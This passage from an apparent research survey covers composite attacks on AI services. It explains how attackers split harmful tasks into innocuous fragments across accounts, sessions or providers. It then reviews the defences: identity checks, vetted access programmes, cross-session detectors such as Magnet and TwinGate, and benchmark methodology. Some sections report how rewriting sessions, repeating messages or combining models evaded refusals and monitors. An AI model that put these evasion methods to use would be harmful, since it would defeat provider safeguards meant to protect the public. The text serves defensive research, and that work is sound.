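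The numbers come from a synthetic catalogue of cybersecurity programming tasks, and language models wrote the matched benign queries. D therefore reflects how many rewritten queries passed the tests, not how many people want each piece. The 94% figure illustrates the formula and is not an estimate for any real service. Protection takes fewer refusals when honest demand for a piece is low. In the replay with about one matched benign query for each attack query, one monitor within the limits held attackers to 40% success with one attempt, though they reached 84% with five. Protection also takes fewer refusals when tasks share pieces, because refusing one piece can stop several attacks. If 80% of the pieces were shared, the refusal rate needed to stop every attack would fall from 17.5% to 13.4%.

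All of these limits apply to a provider that has only its logs. Sun and colleagues name several ways around them, including verified identity, authorisation for particular uses, costs for new accounts and control over how people use the answers, but they didn't test any of these.

### Verified identity

If every account belonged to a verified person, the provider could put all of one person's accounts in a single linkable group. A ledger for each person would then catch the attacker with three accounts, and someone who had been refused could not easily return unrecognized. The provider would still miss two verified people who pool their answers.

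Providers have begun to check identities for some uses. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic is introducing identity and business checks "for a few use cases", and may prompt users to verify themselves when they use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. An individual needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an identity-verification company, holds the images. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who someone is. It is unclear whether that promise would allow it to join the query histories of two accounts verified with the same ID.

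Verifying a business does less to separate individuals. OpenAI may verify an enterprise customer as an organisation instead of checking each person. All its employees could then form one linkable group, and a large organisation would soon complete the ledger for many tasks. NATO, for example, has used up to 300 billion tokens of input and output per month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. To tell employees apart, the provider would need the customer to pass on a reliable identifier for each one.

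The provider also has to keep queries long enough to join them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of four large vendors' controls, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of data retention. Google's standard period is 90 days, with 60 days for certain powerful models in dual-use settings. A monitor that relied on these logs alone could not join two fragments that arrived four months apart. A ledger could keep a short record of capabilities for longer, but it would still be a lasting profile of what each customer had asked about.

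Identity checks have drawbacks even for people whose requests are never refused. Anthropic doesn't accept digital or temporary paper identity documents, which excludes anyone with no other ID. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates object to AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of users, and that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about concentrating such data with vendors. It adds that Anthropic has not said what share of its users it will check.

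Some companies would check only their heaviest users. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan for know-your-customer checks on "users with high output needs" and caps on requests. This approach makes sense against copying a model, which takes thousands of answers, but it would do little against an attacker who needs only three.

### Vetted access to sensitive capabilities

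A provider can instead leave most queries unrestricted and ask for evidence of a legitimate purpose before it supplies a sensitive capability. In the completion hypergraph, it only needs to restrict one piece of each protected task. Suppose ten honest users want C and eight of them have passed a check. Refusing C to anyone who hasn't passed stops an unvetted attacker and turns away two honest users instead of ten. If vetted users sent 80% of the benign queries for the restricted pieces in the catalogue of 91 tasks, stopping every unvetted attacker would mean refusing about 3.5% of the matched benign queries instead of 17.5%.

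OpenAI runs a programme of this kind for cybersecurity, called Daybreak, with default access and two vetted levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for verified defensive work. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for authorised offensive testing and requires stronger verification. OpenAI reviews each request instead of approving it automatically. It forbids customers from reselling the access, sharing it with outsiders or using it to power their own products. This rule keeps the linkable group closer to the access coalition, because a vetted account that served the public would carry queries from many unrelated people.

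Vetting establishes who someone is when they join, but another person may use the account later. Since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme have therefore had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential protected by a physical device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass a government ID check. Those who don't use the passkey return to standard access. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns of a conflict with automated use. Requiring the key for every call to a model would mean a person had to be present each time, but if it were required only for the first call, someone who stole the session could continue it.

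Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Avis (2026) reports in *Papers at the Front Door* that Anthropic expanded it to three levels for organisations on 6 October. Anthropic verifies every applicant and requires members to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse. It reviews applications for the top level with the US government. OpenAI also doesn't include zero data retention by default. Security firms may hold confidential client data, so data retention could be a serious reason for some of them not to join.

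Avis objects to such gates, citing a hacker who stole data from South Korean financial firms. Investigators traced him through files he had left open on the internet, so an identity register would not have helped to find him. This is a fair point about finding culprits, but a provider that wants to stop a composite attack has to link the queries before it gives the last answer. The case also raises a difficulty for providers, because the attacker used commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Code, alongside an open-source hacking tool that no provider's gate controls.

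These programmes also cover only capabilities that someone has recognised as sensitive. Anyone can still request a fragment as ordinary as a function that reads a file. If every piece of a task is that common, the provider has nothing it can sensibly restrict. Vetted users can also misuse their access, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

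Small applicants may find it harder to get in. The customers OpenAI names include NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Individuals can also apply, but an independent researcher may have less to show a reviewer than a national agency does. The refusal rate should include all honest applicants the vetting process wrongly turns away, but a count of blocked queries would leave them out.

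### Costs for new accounts and delayed answers

The favourable results for returning users depend on attackers having few attempts, and a fee, deposit or waiting period for each new account would make retries harder. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicts that OpenAI's checks on organisations will tie each developer to a single client organisation, which would also make additional identities harder to obtain.

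Such costs are much higher for someone who copies a model than for someone who assembles a single task. A deposit of $100 per account would have tied up $2.4 million in the campaigns with 24,000 accounts. An attacker who splits a task into six pieces and uses a separate account for each would need $600. A deposit large enough to deter that attacker would also keep out many students and small businesses.

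Delaying answers gives the provider time to gather evidence. If it held back answers about sensitive pieces for a day, it could examine the day's queries together and choose the smallest set to refuse, as in the comparison between 22.4% and 17.1%. It could also finish checking a new account or ask a person to review the case. But if the logs are the same whether or not the accounts belong together, collecting more of them won't show which is true. Users also expect replies within seconds, so a long delay is practical only for a few capabilities.

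When a query asks for code, the provider could sometimes run the program on its own machines and return only the result. An attacker would then not have the code to combine with other pieces elsewhere. This works for someone who wants a data file analysed, but not for a programmer who needs the function for a product.

### Answers from several providers

An access coalition can also pool answers from different companies' models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this on 300 tasks that asked for code containing a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model in 2024, nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, whose weights are public, usually answered but lacked the skill. Together they succeeded on 43% of the tasks. Neither model succeeded on more than about 3% alone, even when the researchers split each task and gave it every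 part.

Another public model, Mistral 7B, scored 24% alone and 50% combined with Claude 3 Opus, so the advantage of combining models varies a good deal. A language model wrote the tasks and another judged the results, and both of the combined models are now old. But the experiment illustrates a limit on any provider's records. People can run a model with public weights on their own computers, so the provider of the stronger model sees only harmless queries and no other company has a log of the rest.

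If the fragments came from two hosted services, the companies could in principle compare records, as US agencies have already advised them to do when looking for copying campaigns. But in a composite attack, one company may have supplied fragments A and B and the other fragment C, so neither has an obvious reason to report the customer. They would have to compare the ledgers of ordinary users, telling a competitor what those users have asked about. They would also need a common identifier, and Anthropic says it shares identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires otherwise. Exchanging only the details of banned accounts would expose far fewer people, but it helps only after one company has recognised an attack.

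## Detecting attacks spread over sessions

After a provider has decided whose queries to judge together, or has given up telling users apart, it still has to find a few fragments among months of ordinary conversation. Rereading the whole history for every new query would cost too much, so detectors keep a reduced version of the past. Researchers and providers have tried four main designs:

| Design | What it stores | What raises an alarm |
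|---|---|---|
| Capability inventory | A row of yes-or-no entries for each user | A user holds a set share of the pieces of a listed attack |
| Retrieval by shared aim | Earlier queries, as text or as lists of numbers | A new query seems to serve the same harmful aim as earlier ones |
| Compressed memory | A few dozen of the most suspicious messages | A language model judges that they form an attack |
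| Clustering for review | Summaries of large groups of similar conversations | A human analyst notices a suspicious group |

### An inventory of capabilities

Magnet, the detector proposed by Isak and Dressman, is a capability ledger that a language model fills in. Experts first write a list of capabilities and state which of them each category of attack requires. For each session, the model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks every capability on the list with 1 if the outputs supplied it and 0 if they didn't. If vⱼ is the row of bits for session j, the user's inventory after n sessions is

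V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ.

OR gives 1 at each position where any session has a 1. Magnet flags the user when V contains at least a fixed share of the capabilities that any one category requires.

Suppose the company in the payroll case wants to stop people from working out individual salaries. Its experts list five pieces: annual pay totals, monthly changes in those totals, the dates on which people joined, the pay rate for each grade, and each person's grade. The threshold is 60%, or three of the five. A manager then has three sessions:

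| Session | What he obtains | Bits for the session | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annual pay totals | 10000 | 10000 |
| 2 | The same totals again, and joining dates | 10100 | 10100 |
| 3 | Each person's grade | 00001 | 10101 |

Magnet flags him after the third session. An accountant preparing the yearly audit needs the same totals, dates and grades, so her inventory is also 10101, or three of the five pieces. Magnet flags her too, although she is not a threat.

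The threshold also doesn't account for how the pieces fit together. Someone who obtains the pay rate for each grade and each person's grade has only two of the five pieces, so Magnet doesn't flag him, even though he can work out every salary. To catch him, the experts would have to list those two pieces as a separate attack.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. The scenarios without a successful attack came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and from failed attack attempts. All three detectors used the same model and the same expert-written list of attacks. The per-session detector judged each session separately. The compression detector selected the 20 messages across all of a user's sessions that most resembled descriptions of the listed attacks, then asked the model for a single verdict. The counts in the table are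 calculated from the percentages in the paper. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of attacks found, and precision, the share of alarms that were correct.

| Detector | Attacks found, of 168 | False alarms, of 168 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 75 | 3 | 61.0% |
| Compression | 121 | 7 | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from joining sessions at all. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compression detector, a difference that could easily be chance. Six false alarms in 168 is 3.6%, far too many for a service where almost every user is honest, although failed attacks are harder to judge than ordinary conversations. The test probably also included hardly anyone like the accountant, because random conversations rarely supply most of a set.

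Isak and Dressman then diluted the attacks with benign sessions. They claim in their introduction that this weakens the compression detector, but in their results every detector's F1 stayed roughly the same. Repeating messages had a larger effect. When they copied one session's messages 25 times, the compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies took up places among the 20 messages it could keep. Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73%, with no steady trend. Copies can't change the result of OR, so this variation presumably comes from the model that reads the sessions.

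If entries in a user's inventory are never deleted, mistakes accumulate. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of wrongly marking each of five capabilities in any harmless session, and these errors are independent. After 1,000 harmless sessions, each capability has a 63% chance of being marked, and there is a 74% chance that at least three are. A provider could delete old entries, but an attacker could then wait for them to be deleted before continuing.

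Storage costs almost nothing, since an inventory of 1,000 capabilities takes 125 bytes per user. The main expense is having a model read every session. Isak and Dressman grouped sessions by a single user ID and assumed that the attacker does not adapt. They suggest that payment details, device fingerprints or network addresses might link accounts better than user IDs. They also left out assistants that remember earlier sessions. Memory could help an attacker combine the pieces of an attack, but it would also give the provider one place to check for them.

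### Retrieval by shared aim

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider has no reliable information about who sent which query. Its detector therefore searches the whole service's traffic for earlier queries that serve the same aim as the new one. An ordinary similarity detector would miss most of them, so *TwinGate* trains an encoder to place fragments of one attack close together even when their subjects differ.

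The encoder turns query i into a list of numbers zᵢ, scaled so that the product zᵢ·zⱼ is close to 1 when two queries lie close together. For each fragment i of a harmful goal, training reduces

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} log[exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ)],

where P(i) contains the other fragments of that goal and the goal itself, and τ is a constant. Lᵢ falls as the fragment moves towards the members of P(i) and away from everything else. Harmless queries appear only in the sum over j, so training pushes them away from harmful fragments without pulling them towards one another.

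When a query arrives, TwinGate first compares it with earlier ones using an ordinary encoder. If the query is almost identical to an earlier one, TwinGate gives it the same verdict. Otherwise, TwinGate applies the trained encoder and blocks the query if any earlier query is close enough to it. The first fragment of an attack therefore gets through if nobody has asked for anything related before.

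Sun, Li and colleagues built a collection of 3.62 million requests, including fragments of 8,681 harmful goals and about 250,000 harmless ones. They used the same three models to split both kinds, so the encoder could not rely on a difference in style. On goals absent from the training data, TwinGate blocked at least one fragment of more than 76% of harmful goals and refused fewer than 0.2% of harmless queries. At ten million harmless queries a day, a 0.2% rate would mean 20,000 refusals a day.

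An attack counts as caught in this test even if the answers that got through were enough to complete it. In a stricter version of the test, the first block came at position 2.65 on average, after one or two answers. Requiring two matching queries before a block lowered the share of attacks caught from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

In a live test, an automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time with no defence and 9% with TwinGate, partly because TwinGate also stored the attacker's failed attempts and recognised later queries from them. Attackers with full knowledge of the system reached at most 18%. The paper also proves a limit on how many fragments of one goal can escape the threshold:

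n ≤ (2R/r)^d.

Here R is the radius of the region that contains the goal's fragments, r is the smallest distance between two fragments that avoids a block, and d is the number of dimensions. With R = r and d = 100, the limit is about 10^30, so the measured success rates are much better evidence of protection than the theorem.

The harmless queries in these tests came from other tasks, so few of them were matched benign queries. Suppose three strangers ask for pieces A, B and C of the abstract task h, in that order, and the encoder has learned that all three serve h. TwinGate answers the request for A and blocks those for B and C. It then answers anyone who asks for A in nearly the same words, but refuses anyone who asks for B or C. If B had arrived first, TwinGate would answer requests for B and refuse those for A. TwinGate is therefore even stricter than a single ledger for all users, which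 would refuse only the piece that completes h. Its false-positive rate could be far higher among people who need B for their work.

TwinGate's encoders have about 400 million parameters, and four GPUs handled more than 1,700 queries a second, compared with about 200 for monitors built on language models of around seven billion parameters. Memory limits TwinGate more than speed does. One 40-gigabyte GPU held about six million past queries, which is an hour of traffic at 1,700 a second. To save space, TwinGate can merge similar entries and drop those that have gone longest without a match. Detection held up when memory had room for a quarter of the test traffic but deteriorated badly when it had room for only a tenth. For a service with ten million queries a day, a quarter of one year's traffic would still be about 900 million entries, which would need roughly 150 such GPUs.

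*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* separates finding related queries from judging them, and gives a reason to expect missed fragments to matter more as models improve. Let L be the average negative log-probability, in nats, that the combined answers yield a particular forbidden result. The paper proves that the risk is at least e^(−L), so if L falls from 2 to 1, this lower limit rises from 14% to 37%.

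The researchers tested whether larger models lower such a loss by taking 100 harmless sets of how-to instructions and putting the separate facts from each, but not the instructions themselves, into a training text. Wider models gave the withheld instructions a higher probability. However, the models were tiny, with only three layers. The paper's main text and appendix also describe the control group differently, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the inserted facts. The theory doesn't imply that risk always grows with scale, because the training data must already contain the ingredients.

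The defence uses a small encoder, IntentAlign-MiniLM, trained to place queries for the same goal close together whether or not the goal is harmful. In the paper's harmless example, questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration belong to one robotics project. For each new query, the system retrieves the K closest earlier ones. A language model then infers the likely task from all of these queries and classifies it as harmful or harmless.

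With Qwen3-8B as the judge, raising K from one to five increased the share of harmful cases recognised from 52% to 74%, with a precision of 91%. Given five fragments that did belong to the same goal, the judge recognised 77%, so most of the remaining misses came from its judgement, not from the search. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, raised fewer false alarms but recognised only 59% with the retrieved queries.

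Finding fragments among unrelated traffic was fairly easy. In a bank of 50,000 real user messages, the closest match to a fragment came from the same goal 96% of the time. Adding queries that resembled the fragments but served other goals lowered this to 77%. In the hardest version of the test, the five encoders tested found a correct closest match for only 51–62% of harmful fragments, compared with 88–96% of harmless ones. Matched benign queries are the extreme form of this problem. The paper warns that the system may combine unrelated people's queries into an apparently harmful goal, and recommends it for monitoring and triage. The system also calls a language model for every query it checks, so it costs more to run than TwinGate.

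### A short memory of suspicious messages

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested a detector that keeps a ranked memory of up to 50 entries. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, contains 26 attacks, 14 ordinary benign scenarios and 14 benign scenarios that resemble attacks. Each scenario gives an AI agent a written policy. For example, a customer support agent may discuss orders but not reveal internal systems.

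Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every scenario in three ways: one session at a time, from the full log of all sessions, and from the memory alone. To create a second version of the attacks, another model rewrote the sessions that the per-session judge had flagged, stopping when the judge accepted them or after six attempts.

| What the judge read | Attacks found, original version | Attacks found, rewritten version | False alarms on difficult benign scenarios |
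|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| The memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The judge missed half of the rewritten attacks even though it received the full log, which never filled more than 15% of its context window. In six of the missed attacks, at least one session still looked suspicious on its own, but the judge overlooked it among the harmless ones. Yang and colleagues found a similar decline in monitors that read long transcripts of AI agents.

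The memory's advantage is smaller for composite attacks in the strict sense, where no session looks harmful alone. The original version had no such attacks. After the rewriting there were 12, of which the memory found six and the full log found five. Most of the memory's lead came from attacks that the per-session judge also caught.

The rewriting also targeted the per-session judge, so nobody tried to defeat the memory directly. Isak and Dressman's test with repeated messages suggests that someone could defeat it. Azarafrooz lists 22 to 40 messages for each attack, fewer than the 50 entries the memory can hold, so the memory's limited size can't explain the improvement unless the memory splits messages. Merging and reordering the messages may have helped. He asks readers to treat the results as directional, because the samples are small and all the models come from one company.

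Reading a memory of 50 entries takes little compute, but the order of the entries affects how much. A language model can reuse earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of a text. On average, only the first 44% of the memory stayed the same from one message to the next, so the model had to process the rest again.

### Clustering traffic for human review

All these detectors need some description or examples of the harm they should find. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to discover unanticipated uses of its models. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. An encoder and a standard clustering method then group similar descriptions, and another model gives each group a title and summary. Human analysts can explore the groups on a map and see, for instance, which ones are growing quickly, without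 having to read the conversations.

Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues say this kind of coordinated misuse can't be seen in individual conversations. In a test on almost 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the true categories with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so ten million would cost about $4,900.

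Clio is much less suited to detecting a composite attack by one person. To protect privacy, it discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, so three fragments from one user would not form a group by themselves. Clio also groups conversations by subject, so fragments on different subjects would end up in different groups, among honest users' queries.

Clio's privacy protections are disputed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and presented a pilot in August 2026 that lets outside researchers study its data. Anthropic said a third-party audit was "unable to reidentify any users". Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical conversations and found that a user's private information can leak despite the layered protections. They argue that the audit did not consider attackers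 who exploit the wider access. Several other providers have built comparable systems, most of which also rely on layers of filters. One exception, URANIA, gives formal privacy guarantees.

### Whether to track intent or capability

Azarafrooz argues that a detector should read users' prompts, because the intention behind an attack appears there before anything has happened. He models an attack as a chain in which the user's goal G leads to prompts Q, the prompts lead to actions E, and the actions leave a log F. Processing can't add information about the goal, so the mutual information satisfies

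I(G; Q) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; F).

Reading prompts also lets a provider act before the model answers. And because the accountant and the manager hold the same pieces, only their purposes distinguish them.

Isak and Dressman take the opposing view, that prompts are easier to disguise than outputs. CSTM-Bench partly supports them, because rewriting users' messages roughly halved the recall of two of the three judges. The inequality doesn't refute their argument, because it concerns how much the prompts contain about the goal, which may be more than a monitor can extract when their author is trying to mislead it. It also leaves out what the user received, such as whether the payroll totals were exact or rounded, which only the answers show.

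Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "intent". In TwinGate and IntentAlign-MiniLM, it means the task a query could help with, while for a court or an abuse investigator it means what a particular person wants. Retrieval can estimate the task from the text, but the accountant's query helps with the same task as the manager's, so the task doesn't show what each of them wants. In this respect TwinGate resembles a capability detector that has learned its list from examples.

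No experiment so far has isolated the effect of having a detector read prompts, outputs or both. Magnet and the compression detector differ in both what they read and how they remember the past, so either difference could explain the five additional attacks that Magnet found. A fairer test would keep the memory fixed and change only what the detector reads.

Isak and Dressman propose keeping the two signals separate. A provider that did so might treat a full inventory as a reason to review an account, and consider purpose only in that review. An accountant with a verified employer could then keep her access, while a new account that had first asked outright for the forbidden result would lose it.

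### Unforeseen harms and stored histories

Magnet can't detect a category of harm that nobody has listed. TwinGate did well on harmful goals it had not seen in training, but these came from the same four public collections as the training goals, so the test is weak evidence of how it would handle an entirely new kind of harm. IntentAlign-MiniLM may have an advantage here because it groups queries that share any goal, so it could collect the fragments of an unfamiliar attack, although the judge would still have to recognise the result as harmful. Azarafrooz's judge can apply a general policy, such as a ban on sending data outside the company, to an attack nobody has described, but only if the relevant messages rank high enough to stay in the memory.

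Analysts could use a system like Clio to find new categories of misuse and add them to Magnet's list. This would work for misuse that is already common, but experts would have to imagine a rare and very dangerous attack before it could be added.

The designs also differ in what they retain about honest users. Magnet lets a provider delete the conversations after reading them and keep only each user's profile of capabilities. A compressed memory keeps the messages that looked most suspicious, which for an honest user may be questions about an illness or a legal problem. The retrieval defence in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* needs the text of past queries, because the judge has to read them. The paper lists consent, retention, access control and auditing as unsolved problems for any deployment.

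TwinGate stores no user IDs, but one person's queries can cause it to refuse another person's. Someone whose first request for B is blocked can infer that somebody else has probably asked for a related piece. This reveals very little on a public service with millions of users, but inside a small company it might reveal what a colleague is working on.

Deleting conversations protects users but limits what a provider can learn later. If experts add a sixth piece to the payroll list, Magnet can look for it in new sessions but not in old ones whose text is gone. To apply new definitions to past behaviour, a provider has to keep the conversations themselves, including those of users who did nothing wrong.

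## Testing a detector

A detector's score depends partly on the test. Magnet found 75% of the attacks in its own evaluation, while the best monitor within the limits set by *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* stopped about 2%. The two tests used different tasks, attackers and honest users, so the scores don't show which detector is better. A tester has to choose tasks that an attacker would need the guarded model for and measure how often attacks succeed without a detector before counting whom the detector flags.

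### Tasks worth protecting

Each task in Brown and colleagues' test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, must meet three conditions. First, a safety-trained model must refuse a direct request for the task. Second, the attacker's own model must be unable to do it alone. These two conditions match the catalogue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Third, a capable model that doesn't refuse must be able to do the task, because if no model can do it, you can't use it to tell whether a safeguard works.

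Existing tests often fail one of these conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, so an attacker could ask them directly. HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests. After a simple jailbreak, most models, including weak ones, scored over 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime requests, so an attacker could use a free model instead.

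The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from the proxy to make them harder and more clearly harmful. They started with 4,800 candidates and kept the 4,042 on which three strong models, all willing to answer, agreed. Safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of these. The researchers then kept only questions that weaker models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions. They also made 15 cybersecurity questions. An appendix instead describes three rounds of biology questions that add up to 7,500 candidates. By either count, at most about 1% of the candidates were kept.

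The answer key is based on agreement among three models, which could all make the same mistake. Some evidence suggests that the questions measure knowledge of biology. Ten models ranked in nearly the same order on them as on other hard biology tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was only 0.11 for the biology questions in the original proxy. This supports the question set as a whole but doesn't show that each answer is right.

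The questions are dangerous by design, so the team releases them only to researchers who apply, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. The team also tried harmless material such as difficult mathematics, but none of those questions met the conditions, presumably because models have no reason to refuse them. A tester could order a model to withhold something harmless, such as an individual salary, but would learn little about the refusals that providers actually train.

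### Uplift and attack success

For a set of tasks T, Brown and colleagues define uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Here r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the share his own model completes when he asks it directly. The table gives r_attack on the 50 biology questions when the attacker's own model is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each guarded model, it shows the scores for the best of four jailbreak methods and the better of two versions of the composite attack.

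| Guarded model | Direct request | Best jailbreak | Composite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

The composite attack did much better than any jailbreak against GPT-5, but jailbreaks did slightly better against four of the seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini answered most of the questions directly, so the tasks fail the refusal condition for those two models. A provider using such a test has to repeat the refusal check on its own model.

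GPT-5's score rose from 1.3% when asked directly to 50.6% with the composite procedure, but its uplift should be measured from about 25%, which an attacker would score by guessing on four-option questions. The direct score is lower than that only because GPT-5 refused. Measured from 25%, the uplift is about 26 percentage points. Even this may be too high, because Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when the researchers ran the composite procedure with no strong model. Compared with this control, GPT-5 added roughly 20 points.

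The test had only 50 questions, so the figure for GPT-5 could easily have fallen anywhere between 37% and 64% on another sample of similar questions. The paper's margin of about two points is much too narrow for this range. Multiple choice is also easier than the work it is meant to represent, because someone who picks the right option out of four may be unable to carry out the procedure the question describes.

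The result also depends heavily on the attacker's own model. With Qwen2.5-72B, success rose from 68% without GPT-5 to 78% with it. With Qwen3-235B, it was 73% either way. Both models could answer most of the questions alone, so the tasks are no longer hard enough for an attacker who can run them. Llama 3.1 405B showed an uplift of 37 points, from 34% to 71%, but partly because it refused some direct questions. A baseline should measure what the attacker's model can do, and refusals make the model look less able than it is.

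The guarded models refused many of the sub-questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42% of them and GPT-5 answered 48%. A query the model refuses isn't an acceptable fragment, so these attacks only partly fit the definition of a composite attack. The refusals would also make the attacker's account easier to spot.

Isak and Dressman compared three ways of delivering the same subtasks. They ran nine models on two harmful tasks, 20 times for each combination of model, task and delivery method, for a total of 1,080 runs. On average, attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs when all the subtasks arrived in one message, 26% when they arrived over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a new session. The share of failures that were refusals fell in the same order.

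This supports the idea that separate sessions hide the purpose of a request, but only for some models. Splitting the request made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The experiment used only two tasks, so adding a third could change the averages a good deal. It also has no baseline for what the attacker could do alone, so the uplift could be much smaller than the 37.4% success rate.

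### Precision and recall in the benchmark

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector that remembers earlier queries does better than one that judges each query alone. Their stateful detector scores every query a user has sent and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious. A language model reads these and labels the user harmful or benign. Adding memory raised AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 when that model was the specially trained Llama-Guard-3-8B, but from 0.71 to 0.86 when it was Llama-3-70B, a larger and stronger model.

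AUC doesn't tell a provider how many of the flagged users are attackers. For that, the paper reports precision at two levels of recall. It also varies the harmful share, meaning the proportion of harmful queries among harmless ones:

| Harmful share | Single query, 90% recall | Stateful, 90% recall | Single query, 99% recall | Stateful, 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% | 10.0% | 18.7% |
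| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% | 0.3% | 17.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The single-query detector is barely better than flagging queries at random, which would give a precision of 10% in the first row and 1% in the second. The stateful detector appears to perform about as well even when harmful queries are extremely rare, and the paper concludes that it "dramatically outperforms" the single-query detector.

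The comparison favours the stateful detector less than it appears to, because the single-query columns measure precision over queries and the stateful columns measure it over users. Making harmful queries rarer automatically lowers precision over queries, but it doesn't change how many of the simulated users are attackers. If more than about 12% of those users were attackers, flagging everyone would have been at least as precise as the stateful detector in its worst result.

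The last row is especially doubtful. The paper describes simulated histories of 10 to 400 queries. If one query in 4,000 is harmful, even an attacker with 400 queries has about a 10% chance of having sent any harmful ones. Most of the supposed attackers would then have histories like those of honest users, and no detector could find 90% of them without flagging nearly everybody. In that case, one would expect precision to stay steady, because it would equal the share of attackers in the test. So the AUC figures are better evidence for the stateful detector than this table. A clearer experiment would give each attacker the full set of fragments for one task and then add more and more harmless queries around them.

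The table's "FPR" columns show the share of flagged users or queries that are honest (1 minus the precision). FPR normally stands for the false-positive rate, which is the share of honest users whom the detector flags. The two can differ by a factor of a thousand.

### When attackers are rare

Suppose a service has ten million users and one in 100,000 is an attacker. A detector finds 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users (its false-positive rate). It flags 90 of the 100 attackers and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 honest users, so only about 0.9% of the users it flags are attackers.

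In general, if π is the share of users who are attackers, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

When π is tiny, precision depends far more on the false positive rate f than on the recall r. Raising recall from 90% to 100% in the example catches ten more attackers but leaves precision at about 1%. At 90% recall, f would have to fall to 0.0009%, or about one honest user in 111,000, for half the flags to be right. The example's prevalence of one in 100,000 is invented, so a tester should calculate precision for several values of π.

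*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists this mistake among ten common faults in research on security detectors. In its example, even a detector that finds 99% of attacks with 1% false positives produces 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones when there is one attack for every 100 harmless cases.

Small tests can't show that a detector's false-positive rate is low enough. Magnet raised six false alarms in 168 scenarios that contained no successful attack, which is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 8%. A tester who sees no false alarms among n honest users can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 honest users without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.0009% takes more than 330,000.

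A detector with low precision can still be useful if a flag only starts a review. Suppose a second check correctly confirms 90% of the flagged attackers and wrongly confirms 1% of the flagged honest users. Of the 10,090 flagged users, it would confirm 81 attackers and 100 honest people, raising precision to 45%. At ten minutes per case, human reviewers would need about 1,700 hours to review every flag. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but an accountant who needs every piece of a protected set for her work would probably look suspicious to both.

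### How a test can flatter a detector

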